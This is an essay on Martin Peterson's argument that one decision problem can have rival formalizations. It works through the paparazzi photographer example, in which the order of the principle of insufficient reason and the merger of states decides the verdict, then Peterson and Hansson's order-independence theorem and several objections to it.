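# Martin Peterson on rival formalizations and transformative decision rules

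## One decision problem, two matrices, two verdicts

Descriptive decision theory explains and predicts how people choose, and normative decision theory concerns how they ought to choose. To reach a verdict using a normative theory, someone must first write down a formal representation of the problem, which consists of a set of acts, a set of possible states of the world, and the probabilities and utilities (numerical values) that go with them.

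Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, argues that a single decision problem can have two equally reasonable formal representations that lead to different recommendations. He calls these rival formalizations. If he is right, two people could face the same choice with the same information and goals, make no mistake, and still reach opposite recommendations about what to do. His best-known illustration involves a photographer, three cities and two short rules for rewriting a table.

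### Acts, states and outcomes

In *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009, second edition 2017), Peterson introduces the basic vocabulary with the example of Christopher Columbus on the Canary Islands in September 1492. Columbus had two possible acts, sailing westwards and staying where he was. The outcome of sailing depended on geography he did not know. He put the distance to East India at 2,300 miles, but it is about 12,200. The possible states were that his hypothesis was true, that there was some other land on the way, and that there was only water. Each act has an outcome in each state, and a decision matrix sets out these outcomes with a row for every act and a column for every state.

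| | Columbus is right about the route | Unknown land lies in between | Nothing but water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sail | Wealth and fame | Fame without wealth | Death at sea |
| Stay | Life as before | Life as before | Life as before |

The state in the middle column turned out to be the true one, and Columbus became famous without becoming rich, but this doesn't show whether he chose rationally. Peterson calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the decision maker does what she has most reason to do at the time of choosing. A decision can be one without being the other. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own at Narva and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. The attack was right, but it was irrational given what the king knew beforehand.

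Rationality in this sense depends on every cell of the matrix, including those whose outcomes never occur, and therefore on which cells the decision maker included.

### Ignorance, risk and expected value

The matrix for a decision under risk includes a probability for every state, while the matrix for a decision under ignorance includes none because the decision maker has none.

Peterson's example of the first kind is Louis Washkansky, who in 1967 became the first person to receive a transplanted human heart. The surgeon, Christiaan Barnard, had tried the method only on animals, and any figure for the chance of success would have been meaningless. Washkansky could choose without such a figure. With the operation, he would live for some time if the method worked and die if it failed. Without it, he would die anyway. Having the operation was therefore better if the method worked and at least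 as good if it failed, a relation that decision theorists call dominance.

Surgeons have since performed thousands of heart transplants, and the same choice is now a decision under risk. Peterson uses recent survival statistics, with the simplifying assumption that a patient's genes alone determine how long the patient lives afterwards. The chances are 7.1% of surviving 0.05 years (18 days), 7.8% of surviving 2.1 years, 13.9% of surviving 3.9 years and 71.2% of surviving 14.8 years. A patient who declines can expect about 1.5 years. The most common criterion for such cases is the principle of maximizing expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each act, and choose the act with the largest total. For the operation this gives

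(0.05 × 0.071) + (2.1 × 0.078) + (3.9 × 0.139) + (14.8 × 0.712) ≈ 11 years,

against 1.5 years for declining.

Doctors had followed nearly all of those patients and counted the outcomes, and this evidence turned the problem from a decision under ignorance into one under risk. The photographer will also go from no probabilities to definite ones, but without counting anything.

### Two phases of a rational choice

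A rational choice has two phases. The decision maker first settles on a representation of the problem, a step called framing, editing or problem specification, and then picks an act from that representation by some criterion, such as maximizing expected value. Decision theorists have focused mostly on the second phase. Peterson's textbook has one chapter on the matrix itself, while its chapters on ignorance and risk cover various criteria for choosing from a matrix that is already given.

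The first phase leaves a lot open. Columbus's matrix has three columns, but it could have had more or fewer. He could have split the unknown land into a large continent and a few islands, or combined it with the case in which his hypothesis was true, though the outcome would then have been vaguer. The economist Eric Maskin (1979) observes in passing, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, that there are many ways to describe nature, so many different lists of states could apply to the same world.

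Peterson studies the first phase through what he calls transformative decision rules, which convert one formal representation into another. The photographer needs two of these rules.

One is the principle of insufficient reason. If the probabilities of the states are unknown, the decision maker may replace the problem with one in which every listed state has the same probability, so three states get 1/3 each and two states get 1/2 each. The usual rationale is that someone with no reason to think one state likelier than another has no reason to assign them unequal probabilities. Maskin also calls the principle the Laplace criterion and defines it without mentioning probability, as the rule of choosing the act whose utilities have the highest sum over all the listed states. The two versions always agree, because assigning equal probabilities amounts to dividing each sum by the number of states,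 which doesn't change the ranking.

The other rule is the merger of states. If two or more states have identical outcomes under every act, the decision maker should merge them into one and add their probabilities, if these are known. Luce and Raiffa have this rule as Axiom 11 in *Games and Decisions* (1957). On its face, the rule is hard to object to, because a duplicate column seems to make no difference to what anyone should do. Washkansky, for example, had no need to consider separately whether the method would fail on a Monday or on a Tuesday. Maskin traces a close relative, the deletion of repetitious states, to John Milnor and to Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. He thinks it expresses the idea of complete ignorance better than any other condition on his list, because it makes the division of a state into substates irrelevant to the choice.

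Peterson formulates the principle of insufficient reason as a permission and the merger of states as something closer to an instruction. Neither rule specifies which to apply first.

### The photographer

The example is in section 2.4 of the textbook, and the forum user lukeprog reproduced it at length in *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, a post asking whether decision theorists agree on a solution. A paparazzi photographer in America hears a rumour that the actress Julia Roberts will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. The photographer knows nothing about the probabilities and must either stay or catch a plane to Paris. Staying earns $10,000 for the pictures if she appears in either American city, and nothing if she appears in Paris. Flying to Paris earns a net $5,000 if she appears there and $6,000 if she appears in America, for a reason Peterson tells the reader not to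 worry about.

| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Go to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

Neither option dominates, since flying is better in the first column and staying is better in the other two. The photographer wants to maximize expected value, measured in dollars, which requires probabilities for the states.

Suppose the photographer equalizes first. The principle of insufficient reason gives each of the three cities a probability of 1/3. The columns for Los Angeles and New York are identical, so the photographer then merges them and adds their probabilities:

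| | Paris (1/3) | Los Angeles or New York (2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 |
| Go to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 |

Staying is worth 1/3 × $0 + 2/3 × $10,000, or about $6,667. Flying is worth 1/3 × $5,000 + 2/3 × $6,000, or about $5,667, so the photographer should stay.

Now suppose the photographer goes back to the first matrix and merges before doing anything else. Los Angeles and New York become one state, with no probabilities to add because none are there yet. That leaves two states, and the principle of insufficient reason gives each of them 1/2:

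| | Paris (1/2) | Los Angeles or New York (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $10,000 |
| Go to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 |

Staying is now worth $5,000 and flying is worth $5,500. The photographer should go to Paris.

Both calculations use the same acts, payoffs and two rules, but they apply the rules in a different order. Flying beats staying by $5,000 if the actress is in Paris, and staying beats flying by $4,000 if she is in America. The three-column matrix has two columns for America. Assigning equal probabilities before merging these columns gives each column a probability of 1/3, and merging then adds the two American probabilities to make 2/3. Staying is therefore better by $1,000 on average. If the American columns are merged first, Paris and America each get a probability of 1/2, and flying is better by $500 on average.

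The example does not depend on a near tie, either. Let *p* be the probability that the actress appears in Paris. Staying is then worth 10,000(1 − *p*) dollars, and flying is worth 5,000*p* + 6,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 6,000 − 1,000*p*. Staying is better when

10,000 − 10,000*p* > 6,000 − 1,000*p*,

that is, when 4,000 > 9,000*p*, or *p* < 4/9. At exactly 4/9 (about 0.44) the two acts are worth the same. The first procedure puts Paris at 1/3, below the threshold, and the second puts it at 1/2, above it. Any payoffs with a switching point between 1/3 and 1/2 would produce the same reversal.

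A commenter on lukeprog's post does this calculation but wrongly gets 4/11, because they simplify the value of flying, in thousands of dollars, to 6 + *p* instead of 6 − *p*. The verdict still reverses, since 4/11 (about 0.36) also lies between 1/3 and 1/2, but the mistake would mislead someone whose probability is between 4/11 and the correct threshold. At *p* = 0.4, for example, the wrong threshold favours flying, although staying is worth $6,000 and flying only $5,600.

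The arithmetic shows that the two orders recommend different acts, but the matrices are rival formalizations only if they are also equally reasonable, which the arithmetic does not show. Peterson is cautious here. He suggests that it would beg the question to insist that one matrix must be better than the other, asks whether they are perhaps equally reasonable, and concludes that *if* they are, the photographer has rival formalizations. Most of the commenters do not accept that the matrices are equally reasonable, some because they think the photographer uses different information each time. In the pages after the example, Peterson also offers a proof that rival formalizations are possible.

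### Where the argument first appeared

Peterson published parts of the theory separately before the textbook. *An argument for the principle of maximizing expected utility* (2002) already uses transformative decision rules to break that principle down into a sequence of simpler rules, each meant to be reasonable by itself. *Transformative Decision Rules* (2003), an article in *Erkenntnis*, is about the rules themselves. Its abstract defines the class, gives the principle of insufficient reason as one example, and lists proofs of a couple of formal properties among the article's results. The abstract doesn't mention the photographer or claim that a problem can lack a best representation, so the article is a poor citation for the photographer example.

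That claim appears in his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Transformative Decision Rules: Foundations and Applications*, which consists of a summary and seven papers. In Paper III he argues that there is in general no unique representation of a decision problem that is strictly better than all the alternatives. This is weaker than the claim about rival formalizations, because several representations could be tied for best and all recommend the same act. In the photographer's case, the tied representations recommend different acts.

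Between the thesis and the textbook, Peterson wrote a paper on the rules with the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. *Order-Independent Transformative Decision Rules* (Peterson and Hansson 2005) examines when the order in which someone applies such rules makes no difference, the question on which the photographer's decision depends.

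## Rules that transform a problem, and when their order matters

Peterson starts with an exact definition of a formal representation, because rules for rewriting a table can only be studied in general once their inputs and outputs are clear. The results about order concern functions on such representations.

### The four parts of a formal representation

In *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory* (2008), Peterson defines a formal representation as an ordered quadruple ⟨A, S, P, U⟩. A is a non-empty set of acts, and S is a non-empty set of states. P is a set of probability functions that each assign a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of an act and a state. U is a set of utility functions that each assign a real number to every such pair.

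P and U are sets of functions because a decision maker may have several probability or utility functions, or none. In a decision under risk, P and U each contain exactly one function. In a decision under ignorance, U contains one function and P is empty. In an intermediate case, a health official who has two models of an epidemic and no grounds for preferring either can put two probability functions in P. Someone can also add functions while still working on the representation, for example by using the principle of insufficient reason to add a probability function to the photographer's empty P.

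The quadruple has no separate entry for outcomes because utilities attach directly to pairs of acts and states. Peterson also doesn't require the states to be mutually exclusive or exhaustive. He treats whether they should be as a normative question about which representations are good. A table that omits an important state is still a formal representation, though a poor one, and a rule can take it as input and improve it.

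Leonard Savage instead starts with states and consequences, treats an act as a function from states to consequences, and derives probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. Richard Jeffrey uses propositions for everything, including acts. Peterson prefers the quadruple partly because it is neutral between causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates it by what it would indicate. Suppose a genetic defect causes both lung cancer and the urge to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence of cancer but doesn't cause it. Peterson thinks the causal theory handles this case correctly and the simplest evidential theory doesn't. But either theory can use his format, because its probability functions apply to pairs of acts and states, which allows the probability of cancer to differ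 between smoking and not smoking.

The format does include one substantial assumption, which is that everything relevant to a rational choice fits into the four sets.

### What the rules do

In these terms, a transformative decision rule is a function from quadruples to quadruples. Most familiar examples change only one or two of the four sets.

The merger of acts, the counterpart of the merger of states, combines two acts into one if they have the same outcome in every state. A photographer who lists "take the ten o'clock flight" and "take the eleven o'clock flight" with identical entries in every column can replace the two rows with one.

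The de minimis rule removes states whose probability is so small that the decision maker may ignore them. For example, a person deciding whether to cross a quiet street doesn't normally include the possibility of a meteorite strike. To apply the rule, someone has to choose a threshold, such as one in a million. The rule can't be used in a decision under ignorance, because there are no probabilities to compare with the threshold.

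The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed E-admissibility for decision makers with more than one probability function. An act is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one pair of probability and utility functions that the decision maker regards as permissible. Used as a transformative rule, E-admissibility removes every act that is not E-admissible. Suppose there are two states, and P contains one function that gives the first state a probability of 0.3 and another that gives it 0.7, whatever the act.

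| | First state | Second state | Expected utility at 0.3 | Expected utility at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Act Y | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Act Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Y is best according to one function and X according to the other. Z is never best, so the rule deletes it. A cautious decision maker who compared the worst expected utility of each act would choose Z, because its worst is 4 and the others' are at most 3, but she can't choose it if she has already deleted it.

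*Transformative Decision Rules* also counts the precautionary principle as a transformative decision rule. The class therefore includes some rules that are much more controversial than merging duplicate rows. Calling a rule transformative describes its form and does not imply that anyone should use it.

Each rule returns a representation, which another rule can then transform. "*t*, then *u*" means applying the rule *t* to a representation and then applying *u* to the result. This sequence is also a function from representations to representations, so it is a transformative decision rule, called a composite rule. The photographer's two procedures are composite rules that combine the same two rules.

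### Better and worse representations

Peterson and Hansson evaluate a rule by comparing its output with its input and with the output of other rules. For this they use the relation "at least as reasonable a representation as", which holds between formal representations of the same decision problem. Two representations are equally reasonable if each is at least as reasonable as the other.

The comparison uses four values: realizability, completeness, relevance and simplicity. Roughly, a good representation contains acts and states that are really possible, includes everything that matters and nothing else, and is no more complicated than necessary.

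These values can conflict. If Columbus divides the unknown land into a continent and a group of islands, his matrix becomes more complete but less simple. Whether it becomes more reasonable depends on how much the division matters to his choice, and there is no given formula for weighing the four values. The formal results don't require one, because they take the comparison as given and assume little more than that it is transitive. Transitivity means that if one representation is at least as reasonable as a second, and the second is at least as reasonable as a third, then the first is at least as reasonable as the third.

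The comparison also doesn't depend on which act a representation recommends. Two representations can therefore be equally reasonable but recommend different acts, which makes rival formalizations conceivable.

### Why order is a problem

A set of *n* rules can be applied in *n*! orders (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*), so five rules have 120 orders and ten have 3,628,800. If order affects how reasonable the result is, a decision maker with good rules still has to find a good order for them, and someone has to explain why that order is better than the others.

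Repetition makes this worse, because even one rule gives infinitely many procedures if a decision maker may use it as often as she likes. Peterson argued in 2003 that a usable rule must converge, meaning that repeated applications must eventually stop producing more reasonable representations. If every application improved the representation, a decision maker who wanted the best available one would keep rewriting the problem and never choose an act.

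A version of the merger of states could combine only one pair of duplicate columns at a time. It would reduce four identical columns to one in three applications, and a fourth would change nothing. A rule that splits every state in two would instead turn three columns into six, then twelve, then twenty-four. If finer divisions were always more reasonable, applying that rule again would always be an improvement, with no stopping point.

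Once a rule converges, the decision maker can treat the whole series of applications as a single rule. For example, "merge one pair, and continue until no duplicates are left" is one function, and applying it again changes nothing. This settles how to handle repeated use of a single rule, but not the order in which to apply different rules.

### Seidenfeld's objection

Peterson's first answer, published in 2004, proposed structural conditions, including strong monotonicity, for reasonable sets of rules. He showed that together these conditions imply order-independence, which he then called permutability. He took this result to support a theory of framing that prescribes no uniform sequence of steps.

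In the usual mathematical sense, a monotone function preserves an ordering. A transformative rule is monotone if, whenever one representation is at least as reasonable as another, it remains so after the rule changes both. The condition looks natural, since it seems odd for a good rule to turn the better of two representations into the worse one.

The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld noticed a problem with this axiomatization. Under its conditions, no rule can improve on the result of a better rule.

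Suppose rule *t* gives a result at least as reasonable as rule *u* does. If *t* is then applied to both results, strong monotonicity requires "*t*, then *t*" to be at least as reasonable as "*u*, then *t*". Repeating *t* gains nothing, so *t* alone is at least as reasonable as "*u*, then *t*". If the rules are also order-independent, "*u*, then *t*" is exactly as reasonable as "*t*, then *u*". Using *u* after *t* therefore cannot produce a more reasonable result than *t* alone.

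The 2004 conditions imply that a decision maker with ten good rules would do as well by using only the best of them. This is hard to accept, because different rules often repair different faults. Suppose a patient's decision table lists the same state twice and omits an available treatment. One rule removes the duplicate and another adds the treatment. Adding the treatment is presumably the bigger improvement, but removing the duplicate afterwards still helps, which the conditions rule out.

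### Weak monotonicity

Peterson and Hansson keep order-independence as the conclusion but replace the earlier conditions with a single axiom, weak monotonicity. It has two parts, which apply to every representation and to all the rules in the set:

- **No harm:** "*u*, then *t*" is at least as reasonable as *t* alone.
- **No gain from repetition:** *t* alone is at least as reasonable as "*t*, then *t*".

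Strong monotonicity applies to any two representations of a problem. The no-harm part is weaker because it applies only to a representation and what another rule turns it into. If *u* has improved a representation, *t* must not give a worse result on the improved version than on the original.

Order-independence follows from this if the axiom covers composite rules as well as simple ones, including the trivial rule that leaves every representation unchanged. Applied to the trivial rule, the no-harm part implies that no rule in the set ever makes a representation worse. The proof then has three steps.

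1. "*t*, then *u*" is at least as reasonable as "*t*, then *u*, then *t*, then *u*". The longer sequence only repeats the composite rule "*t*, then *u*", and repetition gains nothing.
2. "*t*, then *u*, then *t*, then *u*" is at least as reasonable as "*u*, then *t*, then *u*". The two differ only in that the longer one has an extra *t* at the beginning, which does no harm.
3. "*u*, then *t*, then *u*" is at least as reasonable as "*u*, then *t*". The extra *u* at the end can't make the representation worse.

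By transitivity, "*t*, then *u*" is at least as reasonable as "*u*, then *t*". Swapping *t* and *u* in the argument gives the converse, so the two orders are equally reasonable.

The argument extends to any number of rules. If someone goes through *n* rules in a given order *n* times, the resulting long sequence contains every other order of the rules, with extra rules in between. The long sequence is at least as reasonable as any of those orders, because inserting a rule anywhere in a sequence does no harm. It is also no more reasonable than the original sequence, because repeating a whole sequence gains nothing. The original order is therefore at least as reasonable as any other, and since the same argument applies to every order, all of them are equally reasonable.

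The proof fails without the trivial rule. Suppose *t* turns every representation into one particular table and *u* turns every representation into another, less reasonable table. Using *u* before *t* does no harm, because *t* produces the same table anyway. Using *t* before *u* does no harm for the same reason, and repeating a rule changes nothing. But order matters, because the last rule used determines the final table. The axiom excludes this pair only if it also forbids *u* from replacing the better table with the worse one.

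The theorem shows only that applying the rules in either order produces equally reasonable tables. The two tables may differ and recommend different acts, so a set of rules can be order-independent and still leave someone in the photographer's position.

### Two rules that need each other

A small model with four representations, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, shows how the new axiom avoids Seidenfeld's objection. Let *d* be the most reasonable, followed by *b*, then *c*, then *a*. The rules *t* and *u* work as follows:

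| Starting from | Result of *t* | Result of *u* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* |
| *b* | *b* | *d* |
| *c* | *d* | *c* |
| *d* | *d* | *d* |

Applying the rule *t* to *a* gives *b*, and applying *t* again changes nothing. Applying the rule *u* to *a* gives *c*, and repeating *u* also changes nothing. Neither rule alone can therefore turn *a* into *d*. Using both gives *d* in either order, through *b* if *t* comes first and through *c* if *u* does.

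In the patient's case, *a* is the faulty table, *b* is the table with the missing treatment added, *c* is the table with the duplicate removed, and *d* is the table with both faults repaired. Rule *t* gives a better result than *u* at first, and applying *u* to that result improves it further. Weak monotonicity holds: no step makes a representation worse, using either rule first never makes the other's result worse, and repeating a rule or a composite rule brings no further improvement.

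Strong monotonicity fails in the same model. Table *b* is more reasonable than *c*, but *t* leaves *b* unchanged and turns *c* into *d*, which is more reasonable than *b*. This happens because *t* repairs a fault that *c* has and *b* no longer has, so the reversal is not a defect in *t*.

Peterson and Hansson also consider an axiom called achievability, but reject it because it would revive Seidenfeld's objection. Under this axiom, a rule could not improve on the result of a better rule, so *d* could not be more reasonable than *b*. The model is a good reason to side with them, since it is not irrational to use two rules to repair two faults.

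The new axiom is still restrictive, because its no-harm part rules out any set in which one rule interferes with another. Most of the work of proving order-independence is deciding whether a given set meets this condition. Few other researchers seem to have taken up the question. Peterson and Hansson's article has three Scopus citations, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's record.

### When one rule destroys what another needs

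Some rules interfere with each other. Peterson and Hansson give an example that combines the de minimis rule with the principle of maximizing expected utility.

The principle of maximizing expected utility normally selects an act, but its main step can also work as a transformative rule. This rule replaces all the states with a single state with probability 1, and gives each act a utility equal to its previous expected utility. The best act is then the one with the highest utility.

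Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a plant that would have a one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous accident. The company's de minimis threshold is one in a hundred thousand.

| | No accident (0.999999) | Accident (0.000001) |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 |

If the company applies the de minimis rule first, the accident column disappears. Building is then worth 100 and not building is worth 0, so it should build. If it calculates expected utilities first, building is worth

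(0.999999 × 100) + (0.000001 × −1,000,000,000) ≈ −900,

and not building is still worth 0, so it should not build. Applying the de minimis rule afterwards makes no difference. The only state left has a probability of 1, and the table no longer shows that the figure of −900 comes almost entirely from an event that the company had meant to ignore.

Anyone who accepts the de minimis rule must regard the second procedure as worse, because it destroys the information needed to apply the rule. The pair therefore violates the no-harm part of weak monotonicity, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. This limits how widely a decision maker can rely on the theorem, though it isn't a counterexample. Those who reject the de minimis rule will prefer the calculation that includes the accident, and they can resolve the problem by dropping the rule.

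The de minimis rule can also conflict with the merger of states. Suppose the company lists an accident caused by an earthquake and an accident caused by a flood as separate states. The two states have the same outcomes, and each has a probability of 0.8 in a hundred thousand, which is below the threshold. Applying the de minimis rule first removes both. Merging them first produces one state with a probability of 1.6 in a hundred thousand, which is above the threshold, so it stays in the table. Here it seems clear that the company should merge first, because listing the causes of a disaster separately does not make its probability negligible.

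## Whether the two matrices are equally reasonable

In the company's case, one order is clearly better, so the conflict between the two results is easy to resolve. Peterson needs the photographer's case to be different, with neither the 1/3–2/3 matrix (equalize, then merge) nor the 1/2–1/2 matrix (merge, then equalize) more reasonable than the other. He argues for this using the theorem on order-independence.

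### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The principle of insufficient reason and the merger of states are both permissible, in the sense that neither makes a representation less reasonable.
2. Together, the two rules satisfy weak monotonicity.
3. The two orders of application therefore give equally reasonable matrices.
4. Maximizing expected value recommends staying in one of these matrices and flying in the other.

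The third step follows from the second by the theorem, and the fourth is arithmetic, so a critic has to reject one of the first two.

The second step claims much more than the first. Two operations can each be acceptable even when doing one first makes the other's result worse. Suppose someone wants the total of three bills of $1.40 to the nearest dollar. Adding them gives $4.20, which rounds to $4. Rounding each bill first gives $1 three times, for a total of $3. Rounding and adding are both acceptable, but rounding first gives a worse answer because it discards cents that should count toward the total.

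### How much the axiom carries

The general proof of order-independence uses both parts of weak monotonicity, but the photographer's case needs only the no-harm part. This part requires "*u*, then *t*" to be at least as reasonable as *t* alone, where *t* and *u* may be composite rules.

| Rule *t* | Rule *u* | Result of "*u*, then *t*" | Result of *t* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, then equalize | Equalize | 1/3–2/3 | 1/2–1/2 |
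| Equalize, then merge | Merge | 1/2–1/2 | 1/3–2/3 |

In the first row, "*u*, then *t*" means equalizing, merging and equalizing again. The last step changes nothing, because the principle of insufficient reason applies only when the probabilities are unknown. The axiom therefore implies that the 1/3–2/3 matrix is at least as reasonable as the 1/2–1/2 matrix. The second row gives the converse, because after merging and equalizing there are no duplicates left to merge.

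In the text of their 2005 article, Peterson and Hansson mistakenly attribute to each order the matrix that the other order produces. This doesn't affect their conclusion, because the argument works in both directions.

Anyone who prefers one of the matrices must therefore deny that the two rules satisfy the axiom. Someone who prefers 1/3–2/3 will say that merging first does harm, and someone who prefers 1/2–1/2 will say the same about equalizing first. Both can accept that weak monotonicity is attractive in general and deny only that it holds for this pair. The theorem can't persuade either of them, because accepting its premise for this pair already means accepting the conclusion. Peterson suggests that insisting that one matrix is better would beg the question, but a critic can say the same about insisting that the pair satisfies the axiom.

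Restricting the axiom to single rules would not make it neutral between the two matrices. If *t* is "equalize" and *u* is "merge", the no-harm part implies that the 1/2–1/2 matrix is at least as reasonable as the three-column matrix with 1/3 in each column. Most people would regard the latter as equivalent to the 1/3–2/3 matrix, since merging columns with known probabilities doesn't change any expected values. Someone who prefers 1/3–2/3 must therefore reject even the restricted axiom, while someone who prefers 1/2–1/2 can accept it.

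### Does merging discard information?

Few philosophers have replied to the argument in print. Mikaël Cozic reviewed Peterson's *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory* in 2011, but his reference list includes none of Peterson's articles on transformative rules, only a 2004 article on a new axiomatization of expected utility. The list therefore gives no sign of a reply to the argument about rival formalizations. The fullest set of objections is in the comments on *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*.

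One commenter argues that merging Los Angeles and New York into "America" throws away information and so changes the problem. The principle of insufficient reason relies on a symmetry between the states. On this view, the three cities are symmetrical if the photographer knows nothing else about them, but Paris and America are not, because America contains two of the cities. The photographer would have to ignore that difference to treat Paris and America alike.

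Another commenter asks in reply what would happen if someone divided Paris into two districts. The question is serious because dividing Paris can change which option is better, even though the actress's plans stay the same. Suppose the table has *k* columns for Paris and *m* for America, and the photographer gives every column the same probability. The probability of Paris is then *k*/(*k* + *m*), and staying is better only if this is below 4/9, that is, if 5*k* < 4*m*. With two American columns, staying is better if Paris has one column, and flying is better if it has more. Two districts put Paris at 1/2, the same figure as merging first, and the twenty arrondissements would put it at 20/22, or about 0.91.

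The defender of three columns answers that the geography is misleading, because everyone knows that cities have parts. On this view, replacing the cities with the labels A, B and C makes it clearer that combining B and C changes the problem. The reply is that someone could equally well have used the labels A1, B1 and B2, which suggest two groups, and that renaming the states shouldn't change the decision.

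The number of columns is sometimes evidence about the probabilities. A further comment mentions cases in which someone is known to have shuffled the labels at random. If the actress's agent drew one of the three cities from a hat, Paris would have a probability of 1/3, and it would be a mistake to merge the two American cities before assigning equal probabilities. If the agent tossed a coin to choose between France and America, Paris would have a probability of 1/2, and it would be a mistake to give the three cities equal probabilities. But a photographer who knew about the hat or the coin would face a decision under risk and would not need the principle of insufficient reason. In Peterson's example the photographer has only a rumour that mentions three cities. The objection succeeds if the way the rumour divides up the possibilities is evidence of how the actress chose, and nothing in the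 example indicates that it is.

### The comparison with the de minimis case

The commenter's objection resembles Peterson and Hansson's own explanation of what goes wrong in the example of the company and its plant. There, calculating expected utilities first removes the small probability that the de minimis rule depends on. Merging first likewise removes the number of American cities from the table, so equalizing then uses the number of columns that remain. If the original number matters, the photographer's pair of rules violates the no-harm part of weak monotonicity for the same reason the company's pair does.

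The one-in-a-million chance of an accident is a fact about the plant, but the number of columns may only reflect how someone wrote the table. If so, losing that information would be harmless and perhaps an improvement.

But this defence of merging first also counts against equalizing first. If listing earthquake and flood separately should not make the risk of an accident negligible, then listing two American cities separately should not make America more probable. Equalizing first gives America extra probability for its extra column, and merging then preserves it by adding the two figures. A critic of either matrix can therefore call the order that produced it a case of interference.

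To defend equal reasonableness, Peterson and Hansson need a reason to think that neither kind of interference occurs here, or that the two kinds are equally bad. The best reason available is probably that the photographer has no evidence for either way of counting. This is sensible, but it doesn't come from the theorem, and it may show less than they need. If nothing favours either matrix, the two might be equally reasonable, or there might be no fact about how they compare. One test is to improve one matrix slightly, for example by removing a redundant act. If the two were equally reasonable, the improved matrix should now be more reasonable than the other. Someone who still can't rank them should conclude that they were not equal. The theorem assumes that the comparison is transitive, but transitivity doesn't guarantee that any two representations are comparable.

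### Two priors, or a missing one

Several commenters think the puzzle comes from the probabilities, not the table. One argues that the photographer's Bayesian prior for Paris, the probability assigned before any further evidence, was already 1/3, and that redrawing the table does not justify changing it. This misdescribes the second procedure, in which the photographer merges before assigning any probabilities and never assigns Paris a probability of 1/3.

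A better version of the objection is that the photographer can know nothing about the three cities, or nothing about the two countries, but not both. This is correct if "knowing nothing" means regarding the listed states as equally probable, since Paris can't have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2 at once. If it means having no evidence, the photographer can know nothing about both. The principle of insufficient reason is supposed to lead from having no evidence to assigning equal probabilities, and the example shows that the probabilities it assigns depend on whether the states are listed as cities or countries.

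Another commenter asks why anyone should be surprised that incompatible priors lead to different recommendations, and adds that a more accurate map of the territory produces better decisions, so three cities are preferable to two continents. The disagreement is unsurprising once the two priors are in place, but the second point depends on the more detailed list also having more accurate probabilities. An even more detailed map could show every street in Paris, but giving each street the same probability as Los Angeles would not help the photographer.

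A related objection is that the photographer has no complete decision problem until someone supplies a prior. The commenter who raises it defines a fully specified problem as a function that takes a strategy and a random number generator and returns a utility score. On this definition the original table is incomplete. Equalizing adds information, and equalizing after rearranging the columns adds different information, so the two matrices represent different problems and can't be rivals. Lukeprog replies that this restates Peterson's point, because there are still several reasonable ways to complete the specification. That seems right, because the photographer has only one choice to make, whether to board the plane, and treating the completed matrices as different problems doesn't determine which one to solve.

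One commenter suggests Solomonoff induction as a general method of supplying the prior. It gives a higher probability to sequences of symbols that shorter computer programs can generate. The probabilities depend on a reference machine, which is roughly the programming language. The method's defender thinks people can usually agree on a simple one. A critic answers that agreeing on a convention doesn't make it correct, and that the probability of finding Julia Roberts in New York shouldn't depend on how words are spelled. The method would replace the choice between lists of states with a choice between languages.

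The defender also points out that people know a lot about the actress and the cities, such as which language she speaks, where she comes from and how large the cities are. A real photographer should use such knowledge to judge whether the probability of Paris is below 4/9, but it doesn't help with Peterson's example, in which nothing is known about the probabilities.

### Must the photographer merge first?

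A later commenter, Derek Wu, also denies that the two matrices are equally reasonable, but thinks that only merging first is legitimate. Wu relies on the wording of the merger rule, under which the decision maker adds the probabilities of the merged states if these are known. The photographer used the principle of insufficient reason because the probabilities were unknown. Wu argues that adding 1/3 and 1/3 afterwards treats them as both known and unknown. Merging without probabilities is unproblematic, because if two states have the same outcomes, it doesn't matter how likely each of them is. The photographer should therefore merge first and go to Paris.

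The natural reply is that "known" means "given in the representation". A transformative rule operates on a formal representation, which doesn't record whether a probability came from statistics or from the principle of insufficient reason. Wu's reading also rules out too much. If the photographer may not add the two probabilities of 1/3, it is hard to see why they may multiply them by dollars. If they may multiply them, they can equalize without the merger. The expected values are then the same as in the 1/3–2/3 matrix, so the photographer should stay.

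To exclude this result, Wu needs a requirement to remove all duplicates before assigning probabilities. Peterson's wording gives some support for one, since merging is close to being required and equalizing is only permitted. But the requirement has the awkward consequence that a tiny change in payoffs can alter the probabilities. Suppose that pictures from New York would earn a photographer who stays $10,001 instead of $10,000. The American columns are no longer identical, so they stay separate and the probability of Paris falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the extra dollar has nothing to do with where the actress is going. Staying now beats flying by about $1,000, whereas with equal payoffs flying won by $500.

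Neither order has a good claim to be the only correct one, because equalizing first makes the probabilities depend on how finely someone divides the states, and merging first makes them depend on small differences in payoffs.

### An old difficulty with a new conclusion

One commenter describes the example as the standard complaint about the principle of indifference (another name for the principle of insufficient reason) and says it has little to do with decision theory as such. The history supports this. Hans-Werner Sinn (1980) traces the principle to Jakob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace and defends it against a problem that Savage devised to discredit it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls the principle's sensitivity to how people individuate states the most influential objection to using it in decisions under ignorance,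 and cites examples from Joseph Bertrand (1889), John Maynard Keynes (1921) and Bas van Fraassen (1989).

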